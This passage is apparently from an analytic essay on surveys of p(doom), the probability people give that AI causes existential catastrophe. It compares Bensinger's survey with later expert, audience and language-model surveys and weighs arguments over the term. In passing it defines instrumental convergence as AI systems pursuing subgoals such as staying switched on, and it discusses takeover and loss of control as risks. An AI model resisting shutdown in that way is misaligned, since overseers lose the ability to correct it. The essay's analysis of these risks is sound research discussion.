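| Buck Shlegeris, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 50% |

Few of these people estimated the same thing. Several estimates cover only a century, while Bensinger set no end date. Christiano estimated an average loss of value, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would give the same figure. He called his estimate "kind of a random number". Aird also warned that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked at length. These fifteen numbers are a poor guide to what a typical specialist believed. Even so, Aird did not think the different definitions explained why Bensinger's results were so high.

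One reader suggested that people understate their estimates in public. In two conversations with people he expected to be put off by high numbers, he had unintentionally given a lower probability of transformative AI within ten years than he usually did. Bensinger thought optimists were also more likely to publish an estimate, partly because of the fear of sounding alarmist that he had described in the argument over Carlsmith's report. He thought a similar fear had helped lead many scientists to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic, or being accused of it. And since few people had published any number, the first to do so might have happened to be optimists, who then encouraged other optimists to publish theirs.

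Aird replied that if publicity were the cause, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than named estimates. Three earlier surveys had been anonymous (the 2008 conference survey, a survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the 2020 scenarios survey), and all three had lower results than Bensinger's. The reader answered that only the last was a fair comparison, because 2008 was long ago and machine learning researchers think about the subject differently from people in effective altruism. But the 2020 result is still hard to explain by publicity, because its respondents gave lower estimates than Bensinger's even though they had more privacy, since Bensinger could see his respondents' names. Aird concluded that several small effects had probably combined: chance, reluctance to publish high numbers, and the influence of knowing that Bensinger was asking.

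## Later surveys and the dispute over asking for p(doom)

The most recent survey of a similar group gave averages slightly below Bensinger's. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on existential risk, surveyed people who planned to attend. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

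Bensinger's median and mean for Q2 were 30% and 40%. The surveys went to different groups and asked about different events, so the difference in results doesn't show that specialists had become less worried. The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war, which should have raised the answers, but it stopped at 2100, which should have lowered them. It also counted a permanent loss of human power whether or not that made the future worse. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another left out futures in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many human values. Even if the questions had been identical, chance could easily produce a six-point gap between the means of two samples this small.

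One commenter objected to calling the attendees "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, told them to read memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that this kind of selection was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

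That reply mostly answers the worry about the memos, which concerns the survey's other questions, on where money and effort should go. It doesn't help much with the risk estimates, because the invitations had already limited who took part. Another commenter listed five camps of people who worry about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

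### Informed or selected

Researchers in the wider field of AI gave much lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Its general question was about the probability of future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

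A different random group answered a question only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median was 10%, twice that of the general question, although a narrower risk cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The narrower question matches Q2 more closely, so 10% is a better comparison for Bensinger's 30% than the general question's 5%.

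AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". A paper from November 2026 still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

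Safety researchers may give higher numbers because they know more about the problem, or because worried people choose to work on it. The 2023 survey allows a partial test because respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar but somewhat higher numbers, according to AI Impacts. If thinking about the subject were enough to produce estimates like those in Bensinger's survey, one would expect a much steeper rise, though people who had thought about it a lot had not necessarily worked on it for years.

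Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides better support for the idea that safety researchers are better informed. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

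The overall relationship was weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field tried to change opinions directly by giving each participant one of four short passages, chosen at random. Their views barely moved, although people learn little about a field from a few minutes' reading. The safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other participants. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, and only 10% of all the people he e-mailed participated.

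Selection can produce very high estimates even among people without much expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the subject was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The audience answered a version of the general question from the 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% band, although only ten of them called themselves experts on the topic.

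The added assumption probably raised their answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 5%. Contrary to Field's pattern, those who knew more about the arguments were no more worried before the event than those who knew less. After the event, nine of the 15 people with little prior knowledge raised their answers and none lowered them, while two of the ten experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

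### How Bensinger used his survey

Bensinger himself later cited his results as evidence of how worried specialists were. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum he asked why machine-learning researchers did so little about a danger that many of them took seriously on paper. About half of those in AI Impacts' 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. He suggested four reasons for their inaction:

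- They confused cautious predictions with cautious decisions.
- They were waiting for an unmistakable alarm.
- They assumed that future AI would resemble familiar systems.
- They thought about extinction too abstractly.

Alongside the 2022 figure, Bensinger wrote that 91% of researchers working on long-term AI topics at several organisations had given double-digit answers to Q2. That percentage covers only people who replied. It would correspond to 39 of the 43 usable answers, or a third of the 117 people he had contacted. It also includes answers of exactly 10%, which had not counted as support for his 2017 claim. His list of organisations included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and omitted FHI, which had supplied ten respondents.

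A commenter called the use of these figures misleading and compared it to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, as evidence that most philosophers do. The comparison is fair for the 91% figure, which is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. But Bensinger's argument about the wider field relied mainly on the 2022 survey and would hold without his own survey. The commenter suspected selection bias in the 2022 survey too, since only about 17% of the people invited had responded.

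The same commenter doubted that a probability given in a survey reflects a belief at all. The commenter argued that many machine-learning researchers distrust long theoretical arguments without direct evidence, and may never treat extinction by AI as a real possibility. They will give a probability if asked, but it does not affect how they think or act.

There is some evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the usual question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting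 any answers. Most named something other than an existential threat.

AI Impacts replies that the lightning result has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all found medians of at least 5%. But a group's median can stay steady while its members' answers fluctuate, so this consistency doesn't show what any one answer means. The objection is weaker for Bensinger's respondents, who worked on long-term AI risk and so had already considered the possibility, though several distrusted their own figures.

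### The case against p(doom)

By then many people were sharing such numbers in conversation as their p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term dates to at least 2010 and spread widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By September 2026 it had reached general news coverage. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained it to Axios readers and listed estimates as high as 99.99%. The list included an estimate of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone giving such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

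Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects disaster unless governments intervene, made five objections in August 2025, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*:

1. A useful estimate depends on what people do. One number hides the difference between the risk if they carry on as now and the risk if they stop.
2. People with the same number may have completely different ideas of how events will unfold.
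3. The estimates are rough, and forcing intuitions into numbers may distort a person's thinking.
4. Most people have no training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things actually happen.
5. In practice the number works like an astrological sign, telling others what sort of person someone is, and this makes it harder to think about the facts without social pressure.

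He suggested asking people instead for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters found problems with this question too. It doesn't specify whether the policy is for one government, a treaty or a company, and several policies might work together when none would be enough alone. "Prevent" could mean reducing the risk to 10% or to 1%. The answer still depends on a person's view of the danger, so it may reveal no more of their reasoning than a probability would.

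Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He wasn't particularly confident in the number, and he thought the custom of asking for off-the-cuff figures made them seem more important than they were.

An older essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, focuses on the term's ambiguity. It might refer to death within ten years, within two centuries, or shortly after someone builds AGI, and these could have very different probabilities. A commenter on the essay imagined two people who both think humanity will very likely lose power to AI but that AI probably won't kill everyone. One counts the loss of power as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only extinction and says 5%. They disagree about whether losing power but surviving would be acceptable, but their answers look like different predictions.

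Even with a clear definition, a final probability doesn't show the evidence behind it. One critic described a habitual pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, then learns of a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. The evidence favoured survival by 11 to 1 (99 divided by 9), but anyone who hears only the new estimate of 90% will take it as bad news. The same critic argued that p(doom) can make people fatalistic. Someone who expects humanity to see the danger and stop in time will give a low number, which listeners may take to mean that there is no need to stop.

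### What a rough number can still do

Several people who responded to these arguments defended asking for probabilities, though often not for p(doom) itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's objections thought that the probability of an AI takeover was "a totally reasonable question" and that it would be crazy to discuss takeover without ever giving an estimate. The commenter thought the main problem was the ambiguity of "doom", because takeover, extinction and the loss of all future value have quite different probabilities. They considered estimates most useful when conditional on particular facts about AI systems and particular precautions, so that people can compare what different actions would achieve. The commenter therefore accepted much of Yudkowsky's first objection but did not share his reluctance to use numbers.

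The host of the interview show *Doom Debates*, who regularly asks his guests for their p(doom), agreed that there was little point in arguing over 30% or 70%. But more than a third of his guests do not accept that the answer lies between 10% and 90%. When he hosted a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, one said over 90% and the other under 0.1%, and he thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. The example supports asking for a rough number when people are that far apart, but it is less relevant to Bensinger's respondents, most of whom gave answers between 10% and 90%.

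Others pointed out that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. "Somewhat concerned about AI" also implies a probability, but leaves the listener to guess it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which readers might take to mean 2% or 40%. One critic of p(doom) answered that listeners at least know a vague phrase is vague, whereas "40%" sounds precise even when two people mean different things by it.

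AI Impacts defends its own surveys on more practical grounds, which don't require the average answer to be accurate. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even unreliable guesses are enough to refute that. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses may be better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

### Bensinger's questions and other designs

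Bensinger wrote his two questions before p(doom) became popular, and they avoid some of its faults. Each names a cause and covers both extinction and a ruinous loss of power, so people who define "doom" differently would have less room to misunderstand each other. But the questions give no time frame, and they don't specify how much of the future's value must be lost to count as "drastically less."

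Q1 also partly meets the demand for estimates that depend on action, because it concerns the difference a huge research effort would make. On the formula given earlier, Q2 minus Q1 is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe that even this effort would not prevent. The mean answers of 40% for Q2 and 30% for Q1 would then imply that the research could reduce the risk from 40% to 10%. This reading is only rough, since some respondents interpreted Q1 differently. It is also of little use for judging policies a government might adopt, because nobody can order two million researcher-years of work.

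The survey asked two questions, which only partly meets the objection that people who give the same number may think quite differently. Two people who answer 50% to both may still disagree about everything else, and Bensinger had to rely on optional comments to find out. Yudkowsky's complaints about rough intuitions and untrained forecasters apply fully to the survey. His complaint about social signalling applies less, because Bensinger published the answers without names.

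In 2023 Bensinger tried a chart on which people could mark their views on many AI questions at once, so that two people with the same overall estimate could see where they differed. The post that reproduced Yudkowsky's objections described the chart as too complex for measuring opinion regularly, though perhaps suitable for a single survey of people willing to put in the effort. Its author preferred to ask for separate estimates of the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk with everything taken into account. A commenter replied that developers won't still be using present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, and that people would quote the first number as if it were the second.

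Professional forecasters have defined the event more precisely. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population, under both slow and rapid AI progress. Their forecasts implied a risk five times as high under rapid progress, because society would have less time to adapt. Using a death toll removes most of the doubt about what counts, but it excludes a future in which everyone survives and humanity permanently loses control. Bensinger's questions could include that outcome.
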